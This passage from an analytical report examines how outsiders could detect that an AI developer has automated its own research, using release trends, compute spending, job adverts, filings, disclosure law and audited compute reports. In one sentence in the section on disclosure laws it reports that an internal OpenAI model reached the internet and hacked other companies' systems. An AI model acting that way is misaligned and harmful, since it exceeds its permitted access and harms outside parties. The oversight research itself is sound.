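| Large capital raise or chip order | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 11% | 7% |
| Compute spending outgrows revenue without a price explanation | 25% | 15% | 1.7 | 16% | 9% |
| Filing states that AI has greatly accelerated research | 45% | 15% | 3 | 25% | 7% |

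Large orders are nearly useless as a sign because the leading developers place them all the time. The second version has a low detection rate because a software-only loop needs no extra spending and because fast revenue growth may hide any increase. Its false-alarm rate would be higher at a company buying capacity ahead of a product launch. The third has the highest likelihood ratio, but a company might pass such a threshold, as Anthropic apparently did, long before AI runs whole research cycles by itself.

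A notice of a major contract can reach the public within four business days, but the chips may not be delivered for another year. Financial accounts cover the recent past, but they take longer to publish. If Anthropic changed its spending on January 1, 2027, accounts for the first full quarter could appear as late as mid-May, about 135 days later. In Forethought's slow case, software efficiency would already have doubled three times by then. The second sign requires two quarters of accounts, which would take until mid-August. By that point, efficiency would have doubled four times and be well on the way to a fifth doubling.

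## Model releases and jumps in capability

AI companies do research largely to produce better models, so if AI speeds up the research, the models should improve faster. Anyone can test a released model, and faster improvement from one release to the next would be more direct evidence of a speedup than chip orders or job adverts. But a company chooses which models to release and when, and observers often have only a few to compare.

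### Frequency, size and pace

More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. An observer can measure the time between releases, the gain per release, or the gain per year, but only the gain per year measures the pace of progress. The table shows a hypothetical company's scores on a capability index.

| Pattern | Time between releases | Gain per release | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
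| Original | 6 months | 8 points | 16 points |
| More frequent releases | 3 months | 4 points | 16 points |
| One long gap | 12 months | 16 points | 16 points |
| Faster progress | 6 months | 16 points | 32 points |

In the second row, the company might be releasing intermediate versions of a model, whereas before it would have finished the model first. In the third row, customers see a jump in capability twice the usual size, but only because they waited twice as long for it.

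Release frequency can be a misleading sign of progress, as some of Google's past releases show. Epoch AI's list of leading non-reasoning models includes three from Google between September 2024 and February 2025. The second came 78 days after the first and scored 2.5 points higher, and the third came 56 days later and scored 0.6 points higher. The gap between releases shrank while the measured pace of improvement fell from about 12 points a year to 4. The margins of error are too wide to show that Google slowed down, but the shorter gap wasn't a sign of faster progress.

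In 2026 Anthropic released at least five versions of its Opus model between early February and late September, or about one every two months. OpenAI's releases included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which customers had by early September. Neither the number of releases nor the version numbers show how much better the models became. A company that sells models in several sizes can release one every few weeks without improving on its best model.

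### How outsiders measure pace

A capability index has to compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a statistical method also used to score school exams. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can get a score from whichever benchmarks it took. Anthropic's own version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most of those benchmarks are internal and few results link them to the public ones, so an Anthropic score of 160 doesn't mean the same as a public score of 160.

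METR measures each model's time horizon using tasks that it has timed people doing. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For years the horizon doubled about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's early 2026 update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. This raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

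A few tasks can change a model's horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes. Its failure on all six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, pulled the whole curve down.

The apparent trend also depends on the success rate chosen. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the horizon for 80% success seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. One possible reason is that noise had inflated the 50% figures for the latest models, as some METR staff also suspected.

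*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's update on public models, reported rapid gains in abilities relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. Measurement gets harder as models improve because METR needs longer tasks and people to do them for comparison.

### Finding a change of slope in a few points

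To look for acceleration, an analyst picks a date, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A result of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after that date as before it.

Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the models came out two months apart, the estimated annual gain has a standard error of about 17 points, which is too large to distinguish a doubling of the pace from no progress. If they came out a year apart, the standard error is only about 2.8 points. Errors of this size are realistic. For example, Epoch AI's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

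Analysts can also find a change of slope by chance if they try enough dates. Epoch AI guards against this by fitting several kinds of curve and checking how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four capability measures it tested showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The size and date of the acceleration varied by measure. Growth in Epoch AI's own index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Although the acceleration was real, it wasn't a sign of automated research, because coding agents were still too weak to do much of the work.

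### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. It did not release the model to the public, but it published results on its own index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of those results, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier pace, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

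The "over eight months" in the title comes from slopes that Anthropic calculated, using two different dates for the start of the second line.

| Second line starts at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals 8.6 months of earlier progress. But a slope of 67.4 points a year implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, not 8. The analysis acknowledges that it may have misread the chart. The fitted line may also have passed below Opus 4.6's actual score, which would make the slope steeper than the gain between the two models. Six months is therefore probably the better estimate. Moving the start of the second line by a single model more than doubled the ratio, so neither ratio is much use for predicting future progress.

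The same analysis converts the jump into a time horizon. If 8.6 months of progress amounts to 2.86 doublings, Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours becomes 87 hours, more than two working weeks. In separate tests, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert over 40 hours. That suggests a long horizon, but three tasks are too few to confirm 87 hours.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this. If Anthropic is right, an observer who took the jump as proof of automated research would have been wrong.

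More training compute could also explain Mythos Preview's jump in capability. Leaked information described a new class of Anthropic models larger than Opus. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training took about 10^27 operations, which is close to the industry's long-run trend but could still be above Anthropic's own. Extra compute would produce one large jump, after which progress could return to its earlier pace. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, which fits this explanation. It also fits the possibility that any benefit from using AI for research is delayed, since Mythos Preview probably arrived too late to help much with Opus 4.7.

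Anthropic's choice of benchmarks may also have exaggerated the jump. A company can improve most on the tests it watches most closely, and Anthropic's index relies mainly on its own tests. The writer Ramez Naam converted the scores to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but he used Claude for the conversion, and at least one score didn't match the public figure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that progress still sped up when Anthropic's models are compared with one another. This holds as long as Anthropic hadn't started optimising more heavily for its own tests.

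### One step or a steeper trend

By autumn 2026, observers were debating whether Anthropic's progress had jumped once or had permanently sped up. Mowshowitz pointed out that the public models alone could support the idea of a single jump, but that Anthropic's internal models made it much harder to defend.

The rough calculation in the table shows why the later models matter so much. It assumes an old pace of 15.5 points a year and compares a single 8-point step in April with a pace 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onwards.

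| Explanation | Points above the old trend, April 2026 | Points above the old trend, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step, then the old pace | 8 | 8 |
| 1.9 times the old pace | 7 | 14 |

The two explanations, a one-time jump and a lasting change, predict almost the same score in April, well within the margin of error, but their predictions are 6 points apart by October. An observer whose data stop in spring can't choose between them. Anthropic's unreleased internal models extended the record. According to Brinsa, METR placed each one at the date when most employees gained access to it, and the newest ones made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

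Including the internal models changed the estimated size of the acceleration much less, from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's confidence interval includes both figures. The interval is too narrow because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include.

A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways, including with public models only (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Assuming the faster pace began ten weeks after staff first had an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. METR stated that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this may apply only to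 the slope, in which case a larger model could still have caused the jump.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, disputes both the need for internal data and the role of AI research. Responding to METR's assessment, the writer says that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary public index and resembles OpenAI's in 2024, when the slope roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

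This is a serious objection, because OpenAI's example shows that a new training method can raise the pace for a long time without automated research. METR partly agrees about late 2025 but disagrees about why progress was still fast a year later, and its main evidence on that is redacted. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic sped up, but much less confident about the cause.

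### Models that stay inside the company

If Anthropic had not announced Mythos Preview, the latest evidence in mid-April would have been Opus 4.7, which was on the old trend, and observers would have seen no jump. Scores for released models are only a minimum for what a company's best models can do, and the gap grows if the company stops releasing them.

Suppose a company doubles its pace of improvement from 16 to 32 points a year and, on the same day, starts holding every new model for six months before release. For the first six months it releases nothing better than what it already had, so its progress seems to have stopped. After a year, its newest public model is the one it finished at six months, which is 16 points better than the starting point. The old pace would also have produced a 16-point gain by then, so only later releases can show the acceleration.

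Release policy can also distort comparisons between companies. When OpenAI's models led METR's time-horizon chart, CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* warned against concluding that OpenAI had the best technology. OpenAI was willing to release models that took many minutes to answer, while Anthropic and Google rarely did. CivAI believed that Anthropic and Google undoubtedly had such models internally but had not released them, probably because of cost or a shortage of computing power.

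OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it to customers. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called Astra probably the company's biggest competitive advantage during that time. Sottiaux said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to its autumn developer conference. A customer would need to know the original schedule to notice that products were arriving early. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI revealed a stronger model, the one behind its Navier–Stokes proof.

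A company can also release a model but restrict the abilities that matter most for AI research. Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. At first, users got weaker help without being notified, but Anthropic later made the restriction explicit. An outsider testing the public version on this kind of work would have underestimated what Anthropic's staff could do with an unrestricted one.

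A developer may stop releasing models for reasons other than secrecy. Anthropic had a safety reason to limit access to Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the company offered up to $100 million of free use for finding and fixing them. A safety problem can also interrupt the research itself, as one did in OpenAI's September pause. The new model may also be disappointing or too expensive to run for millions of customers.

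The next release can help an observer tell these cases apart. If a company that normally gains 16 points a year releases nothing for nine months, a model 12 points better than the last one is on trend. A smaller gain would suggest that the company had failed or lost time, and a much larger one would suggest that it had sped up. But the company could release a weaker model and keep its best one for itself. The silence is also hard to interpret before the release, when a warning would be most useful.

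### Discoveries as a check on benchmarks

Benchmarks measure performance on prepared tests, so an acceleration in real discoveries would be useful separate evidence. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) looked for one in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. It treated January 2026 as the point when AI's effect might start to show.

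The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities. The table covers cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products. The last column scales each 2026 count up to a full year.

| Source | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
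| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

Most of the extra vulnerabilities discovered in cURL and OpenSSL show some sign of AI involvement, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's do. The number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew much more slowly than the number discovered, though attackers can exploit a vulnerability months or years after its discovery.

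Mathematics had probably accelerated too. New combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but counts of papers can exaggerate progress. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined open academic papers up to June and found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. Solved problems are better evidence, and Cunningham and Rush found three problems on well-known lists that AI had helped solve in 2026. That was weak evidence in August, but OpenAI's proofs in September and October have made the acceleration much clearer.

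Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in the third area, algorithms, which is the closest to AI research. They examined seven long-running records, including the strength of a chess program and the speed of software for solving optimisation problems. The most relevant is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Progress had been regular since September 2025, but the five improvements credited to AI made up a fairly small share of the total. In another contest, an AI system cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by about 23%, which was not unusually large compared with past improvements.

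Despite these results, Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that AI companies were finding better algorithms faster without disclosing them. Progress in public contests didn't accelerate as sharply as vulnerability reports did, so faster progress at one developer is less likely to be a false alarm caused by tools available to everyone.

The rise in the number of vulnerabilities found is weak evidence that a developer is automating its research. Outsiders can find vulnerabilities with rented models, and the increase may partly reflect how much people spend looking for them. It shows that AI has become very good at some kinds of technical discovery, but not which company, if any, has automated its own research.

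### Detection rate, false alarms and lag

The rates below are guesses for an observer who starts with a 10% probability that the developer is automating its own research. A jump means that a released model is at least six months ahead of the company's own trend. A steeper trend means that scores rise at least 1.5 times as fast as before across several releases. The rates cover six months, except the rate for a steeper trend, which needs a year.

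| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases become more frequent | 40% | 35% | 1.1 | 11% | 9% |
| One released model jumps ahead | 30% | 15% | 2 | 18% | 8% |
| Released models follow a steeper trend | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 21% | 6% |
| Company stops releasing its best models | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 13% | 9% |

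The false-alarm rate for a steeper trend is based partly on past accelerations. The trend steepened once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic between early 2023 and late 2026, or twice in about seven and a half company-years, and AI had not taken over all of the research in either case. The detection rate is higher than for most other signs because automated research should eventually produce better models, but it would fall well below 60% at a company that kept its best models internal.

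Outside observers see a research improvement only after a lag, because the developer first has to turn it into a finished model. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to later stages. Testing and releasing the model takes more time, and observers then have to wait for further models to confirm a trend.

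Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025. The first striking public evidence came six months later with Mythos Preview, but it didn't show whether capability had jumped once or had started improving faster. METR's estimate came 13 months after the acceleration began and relied on internal models. In Forethought's slow case, software efficiency would have doubled three times within the first six months and five times within 13 months.

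## Innocent explanations and deliberate concealment

A company can slow its service, advertise fewer research jobs and delay a model without automating its research or hiding anything. Ordinary business pressures often produce several of these signs together, so a cluster of signs can be as misleading as a single one. A company that had automated its research might want to hide this, or to exaggerate its progress if it were raising money.

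### Ordinary causes of the same signs

The table gives the most likely effects of five ordinary causes, with automated research in the last row for comparison.

| Cause | Service to customers | Research-engineer adverts | Papers and public statements | Compute spending | Model releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip shortage | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up, at higher prices | Delayed or limited |
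| Competition | Better for main products, weaker ones closed | More | Fewer on training methods | Up | More frequent |
| Cost cutting | Worse | Fewer | Fewer | Flat or down | Fewer |
| Safety pause | Unchanged, or worse if safety work takes customers' chips | Unchanged | More about incidents | Unchanged | Delayed |
| Share offering | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer forecasts and interviews | Unchanged | Unchanged |
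| Automated research | Unchanged or worse | Fewer | Fewer on training methods | Unchanged or up | Better models, or the best ones held back |

A chip shortage is probably the most common of these causes. *The Compute Crunch*, a newsletter post by saanyaojha, describes how a shortage affects prices, product decisions, reliability and development plans. Use of OpenAI's models through its developer interface rose from about 6 billion tokens a minute to 15 billion in roughly five months, a 2.5-fold increase. Even if OpenAI's computing power grows three- to fourfold a year, it grows only about 1.6- to 1.8-fold in five months, so service could get worse even if customers received their full share of every new chip. A company short of chips would also try to keep them busy at night, which would flatten the daily cycle in its power use.

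Competition makes companies more secretive about training methods and less patient with weak products, such as OpenAI's Sora. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that market pressure may also drive companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents once the agents can do it. Evidence of strong competition therefore doesn't rule out automation.

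Safety measures can make a company seem to have stalled. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period before using a new model for AI research. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also discusses a six-week delay to a pretraining run. The group estimates from its modelling that such a delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Customers might wait weeks longer for a model even though the company's progress had hardly slowed.

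A safety effort could trigger even the strict version of the compute sign, in which service worsens for a full quarter while the number of tokens served stays flat or falls. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. The extra chips for safety can come from the customers' share, and in the baseline case the company gives safety relatively more chips early on. Customers would then notice a sudden cut in service, although capability research had gained no chips.

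A share offering mainly affects what a company says. US law limits how a company can promote itself while it prepares to sell shares, because the prospectus is supposed to be investors' main source of information. Companies also add their own restrictions. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says that Anthropic kept the bankers working on its offering in four-person teams and barred them from working for rivals for six months.

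A company preparing a share offering can usually still publish the kind of factual information it regularly gave customers beforehand. Anthropic published its measurements of automated research in September 2026, while its draft prospectus was still confidential. An offering might explain a cancelled interview or a missing forecast, but it is a poor explanation for a long gap in technical papers.

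### Combinations that are harder to explain

None of the five causes alone explains a large fall in research-engineer adverts at a company that is spending more on computing and still hiring other technical staff. Cost cutting would reduce adverts but also hold down spending. A chip shortage would raise spending but give the company no reason to want fewer engineers. The main remaining explanation is that coding tools anyone can buy have made each engineer more productive.

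Worse service and falling token counts are also hard to explain innocently if the company's models start improving faster. In a chip shortage, the company would normally keep serving as many tokens as its chips allowed. Moving chips from serving customers to safety research could reduce the token count, but it shouldn't make the models improve faster.

If a developer goes a long time without a release and then releases a model much more capable than the earlier trend predicted, a safety pause or a shortage of money would not easily explain the result, though extra training compute could.

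These combinations are much less informative when several ordinary causes operate at once. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training for safety reasons, its revenue was flat, it was reportedly struggling to complete a funding round, and it had submitted a confidential prospectus. If it then advertised fewer research jobs, delayed a model, gave fewer interviews and tightened its usage limits, those circumstances could explain all four changes, but not a lasting increase in how fast its models improved. An observer who counted the four changes as independent evidence would be overconfident.

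### What concealment would cost

A company gives up very little by staying silent. It can leave a figure out of a report or decide not to write a paper without taking any chips away from research.

Keeping everything else looking normal can slow a company's automated research. In the earlier example of a company with 100 units of computing capacity, 30 serve customers, 65 do research and 5 sit idle. Moving the 30 customer units to automated research would give it 46% more computing capacity than the 65 research units alone. Suppose a loop would take 80 days with all 95 units, and its speed is proportional to its computing capacity. With only 65 units it would take about 117 days, so serving customers as usual would delay the company by about five weeks. That could matter in a close race, but the customers also pay for the chips, so many companies would accept the delay.

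Keeping sidelined researchers on the payroll is much cheaper, though they would know what the company was hiding.

A company can release a model weaker than its best, so a weak release shows very little about the best model it has built. A strong result on a fair, unseen test is good evidence of a minimum level of capability, because a company can't release a model that performs better than anything it has built.

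An observer should trust a sign more if it would be costly to fake and if many independent parties can see the underlying fact.

| Outward record | Cost of making it misleading | Others who see the underlying fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and voluntary figures | Almost none, if the company simply stays silent | Staff, some university co-authors |
| Job adverts and headcount | Low | Staff, some applicants |
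| Service to customers | High in chips, though customers pay for them | Customers, independent testers, cloud companies |
| Power use | Moderate | Utilities, landlords, cloud companies |
| Chip orders and accounts | Very high, because false accounts are illegal | Suppliers, lenders, auditors, investors |
| Released models | Low for seeming slow, very high for seeming fast | Anyone who tests them |

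Having more witnesses makes disclosure more likely only if they are free to act separately. Suppose five parties know about a change, and each has a 10% chance of disclosing it within six months. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one discloses it is 41%. If one confidentiality agreement binds all five, the chance could be close to 10%. Google and Amazon sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, so they are less useful as witnesses than two companies without a stake in its success.

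Most outside parties see only totals. A utility knows how much electricity a site uses, and a lender knows how many chips a company has bought, but neither knows whether a person or an AI agent designed the company's experiments. Automation need not change most of the facts that many independent parties can confirm. The most informative facts are known mainly to the company's staff and to any evaluators it gives internal access.

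### Reasons to exaggerate

A company may also want outsiders to believe that its research is accelerating. Faster research suggests better future products, which can help the company raise money, recruit staff and win customers who don't want to depend on a developer that is falling behind.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer. The essay called for slower development and acknowledged that the company's warnings had led to accusations of hype. Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also work as advertising, which gives observers a reason to check the claim but doesn't show that it was false.

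Independent tests gave mixed results. In an August 2026 report, the Washington think tank IFP noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. The results may differ partly because one company can speed up without changing the industry's overall trend. METR's later assessment supported Anthropic's claim that it had sped up, but readers could not see much of the evidence about the cause.

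A company can also exaggerate without saying anything untrue. For example, Anthropic could publish only the share of its code that Claude writes, which sounds much closer to full automation than the share of its research that Claude leads.

Exaggeration makes a claim weaker evidence by raising its false-alarm rate. For a statement in a securities filing that AI has greatly accelerated research, the earlier guesses were a detection rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, which give a likelihood ratio of 3. In an interview or blog post, the false-alarm rate could easily be 35%, which would lower the likelihood ratio to about 1.3. The claim would then raise an observer's estimate only from 10% to between 12% and 13%.

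Companies also have reasons to play down their progress. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Announcing that AI had taken over its research would probably attract more of both. Observers therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every company overstates its automation by a fixed amount.

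### Incentives before and after a public listing

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, investors set its value in occasional private funding rounds. An impressive claim helps the company most shortly before a round, when it can raise the price of new shares. Outsiders have few published accounts to check the claim against.

In an IPO, a company wants a high price, but its lawyers want some protection from lawsuits, which they can get by listing every serious risk they can think of. Anthropic's registration statement had more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. A warning that something "may" happen is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's later statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research was more informative, because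 it described something that had already happened.

After a listing, investors value the company every trading day and read its accounts every quarter, so it has more reason to present bad news gently and keep products on schedule. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the people at Anthropic who have the power to pause a release could still use that power after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic warns that its shareholders would have trouble replacing its directors, which should reduce the pressure. But the share price still affects the value of employees' shares and how easily the company can raise more money.

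Regular reporting also makes a listed company easier to follow. If the company stated in every annual report that people chose the direction of its research, then dropped that sentence one year, observers would notice and could ask why. A private company can change how it describes its research without leaving such a clear record.

A company's forecasts are less reliable after it goes public. US law gives listed companies some protection from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. A company therefore has more legal reason to be careful about predicting automated research in its first prospectus than in a later call with investors.

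### Laws against false statements

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to private share sales as well as to listed companies. It prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, but investors who sue must show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. In a public offering, however, investors can sue the company over a seriously misleading registration statement without proving intent to mislead.

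Regulators have used securities law against exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 over false statements about how they used AI. Both firms were small, and their claims were much easier to check than a claim about who directs research at a leading developer.

Under US securities law, a developer that says nothing about automating its research is in a safer position than one that falsely denies it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an omission violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes a company's other statements misleading. A clear denial in a securities filing is therefore better evidence against automation than silence is.

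California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with safety more directly. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether the developer follows its framework. Developers must also regularly send state officials a confidential summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

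SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also doesn't require a developer to disclose how much of its research AI does. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the internet and hacked other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger, and those activities could include some automated research.

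The EU's AI Act has much larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. But most of this information goes to regulators, and the duties mainly concern models that a company offers in the EU. A model that never leaves the company may not be covered.

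In 2025, Clymer and colleagues recommended that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. The US and British AI institutes then assessed models only before release and had no way to track internal ones. Two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would change part of this. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that had shown they could materially accelerate or automate AI research. The second bill comes closest to making it illegal for developers to stay silent about automated research, although the government would learn of the research before the public did.

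### Outside auditors and audited compute reports

A company can make its statements more believable by letting outsiders check them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. It proposes requiring every frontier developer to give such evaluators roughly the access an employee has.

Other developers have promised less extensive checks. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and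 the companies also aim to hold a board review by then.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The pledges concern safety controls and don't require a company to publish how it divides its computing power or how much of its research is directed by AI. An auditor might learn these things but not be free to publish them.

A November 2026 proposal would fill part of that gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that every two weeks, developers publish how they used their computing power, after an outside auditor has checked the figures. Each company would log every job it runs, convert the use of different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories. The shares below come from a hypothetical example in the proposal.

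| Category | What it covers | Example share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | Requests through apps and the developer interface | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Exchanges with customers that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | Experiments, data, training and internal agents that help to make models more capable | 64% |
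| Other research | Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use | 7% |

Each report would also give an estimated error rate, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category. Dean and Larsen want companies to put these reports in their SB 53 frameworks at first, and later in financial reports or another document where a false statement carries serious penalties.

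Companies and auditors would often disagree about what counts as capabilities research, since better tools for safety work can also make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities research, because wrongly excluding it would let a company keep improving its models under another label. They reject the simplest rule, which is to count all of a company's work, because they think companies should be able to use their remaining computing power for safety research and for customers.

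Dean and Larsen judge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

The proposal is meant to help companies prove that they are slowing down, not to detect automated research. If agents took over experiments that people used to run, the work would stay in the capabilities category, and that category's share might not change. But the company's private log would record which agent started each job, so the company could also publish the share of capabilities computing that agents started. That figure would measure automation much more directly than any of the outward signs. Anthropic has already published a similar figure, reporting that AI-driven work used 12% of its research compute in one week of July.

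The reports would also arrive much sooner than most financial information. If the auditor took two weeks to check each report, a change on the first day of a reporting period would become public after about four weeks. Even in Forethought's fast case, software efficiency would have doubled only about once by then.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor would have to check both that the company's known chips did what it reported and that it had no other chips. Outside records are most useful for the second check. The auditor could compare the company's log with suppliers' records of chips delivered, landlords' records of space rented, and utilities' records of power drawn at each site. A large difference would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

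## Combining weak signs into one estimate

Given the rates guessed so far, no single sign would raise an observer's estimate from 10% to more than 25%. Several signs together could raise it much further, but only if each adds new information.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines several signs by multiplying the starting odds by each likelihood ratio in turn:

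odds after = odds before × ratio of the first sign × ratio of the second sign × ...

To turn odds back into a probability, the observer divides them by the odds plus one.

Suppose that within six months a developer cuts its service to customers, publishes fewer papers, hires more slowly, raises capital and releases a model far ahead of its earlier trend. The likelihood ratios in the table are illustrative.

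| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 0.11 | 10% |
| Service cuts | 2 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Fewer papers | 1.2 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Slower hiring | 1.3 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Capital raise | 1.1 | 0.38 | 28% |
| Capability jump | 3 | 1.14 | 53% |

These five weak signs raise the estimated probability of automation to slightly above 50%. But this calculation assumes the signs are independent, and the first four could easily share a cause, such as a shortage of chips. If those four have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3.4, the total ratio falls from 10.3 to 4.5 and the estimated probability falls to 33%.

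The starting estimate matters about as much as the treatment of shared causes.

| Starting estimate | All five signs independent | First four worth 1.5 together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 53% | 33% |
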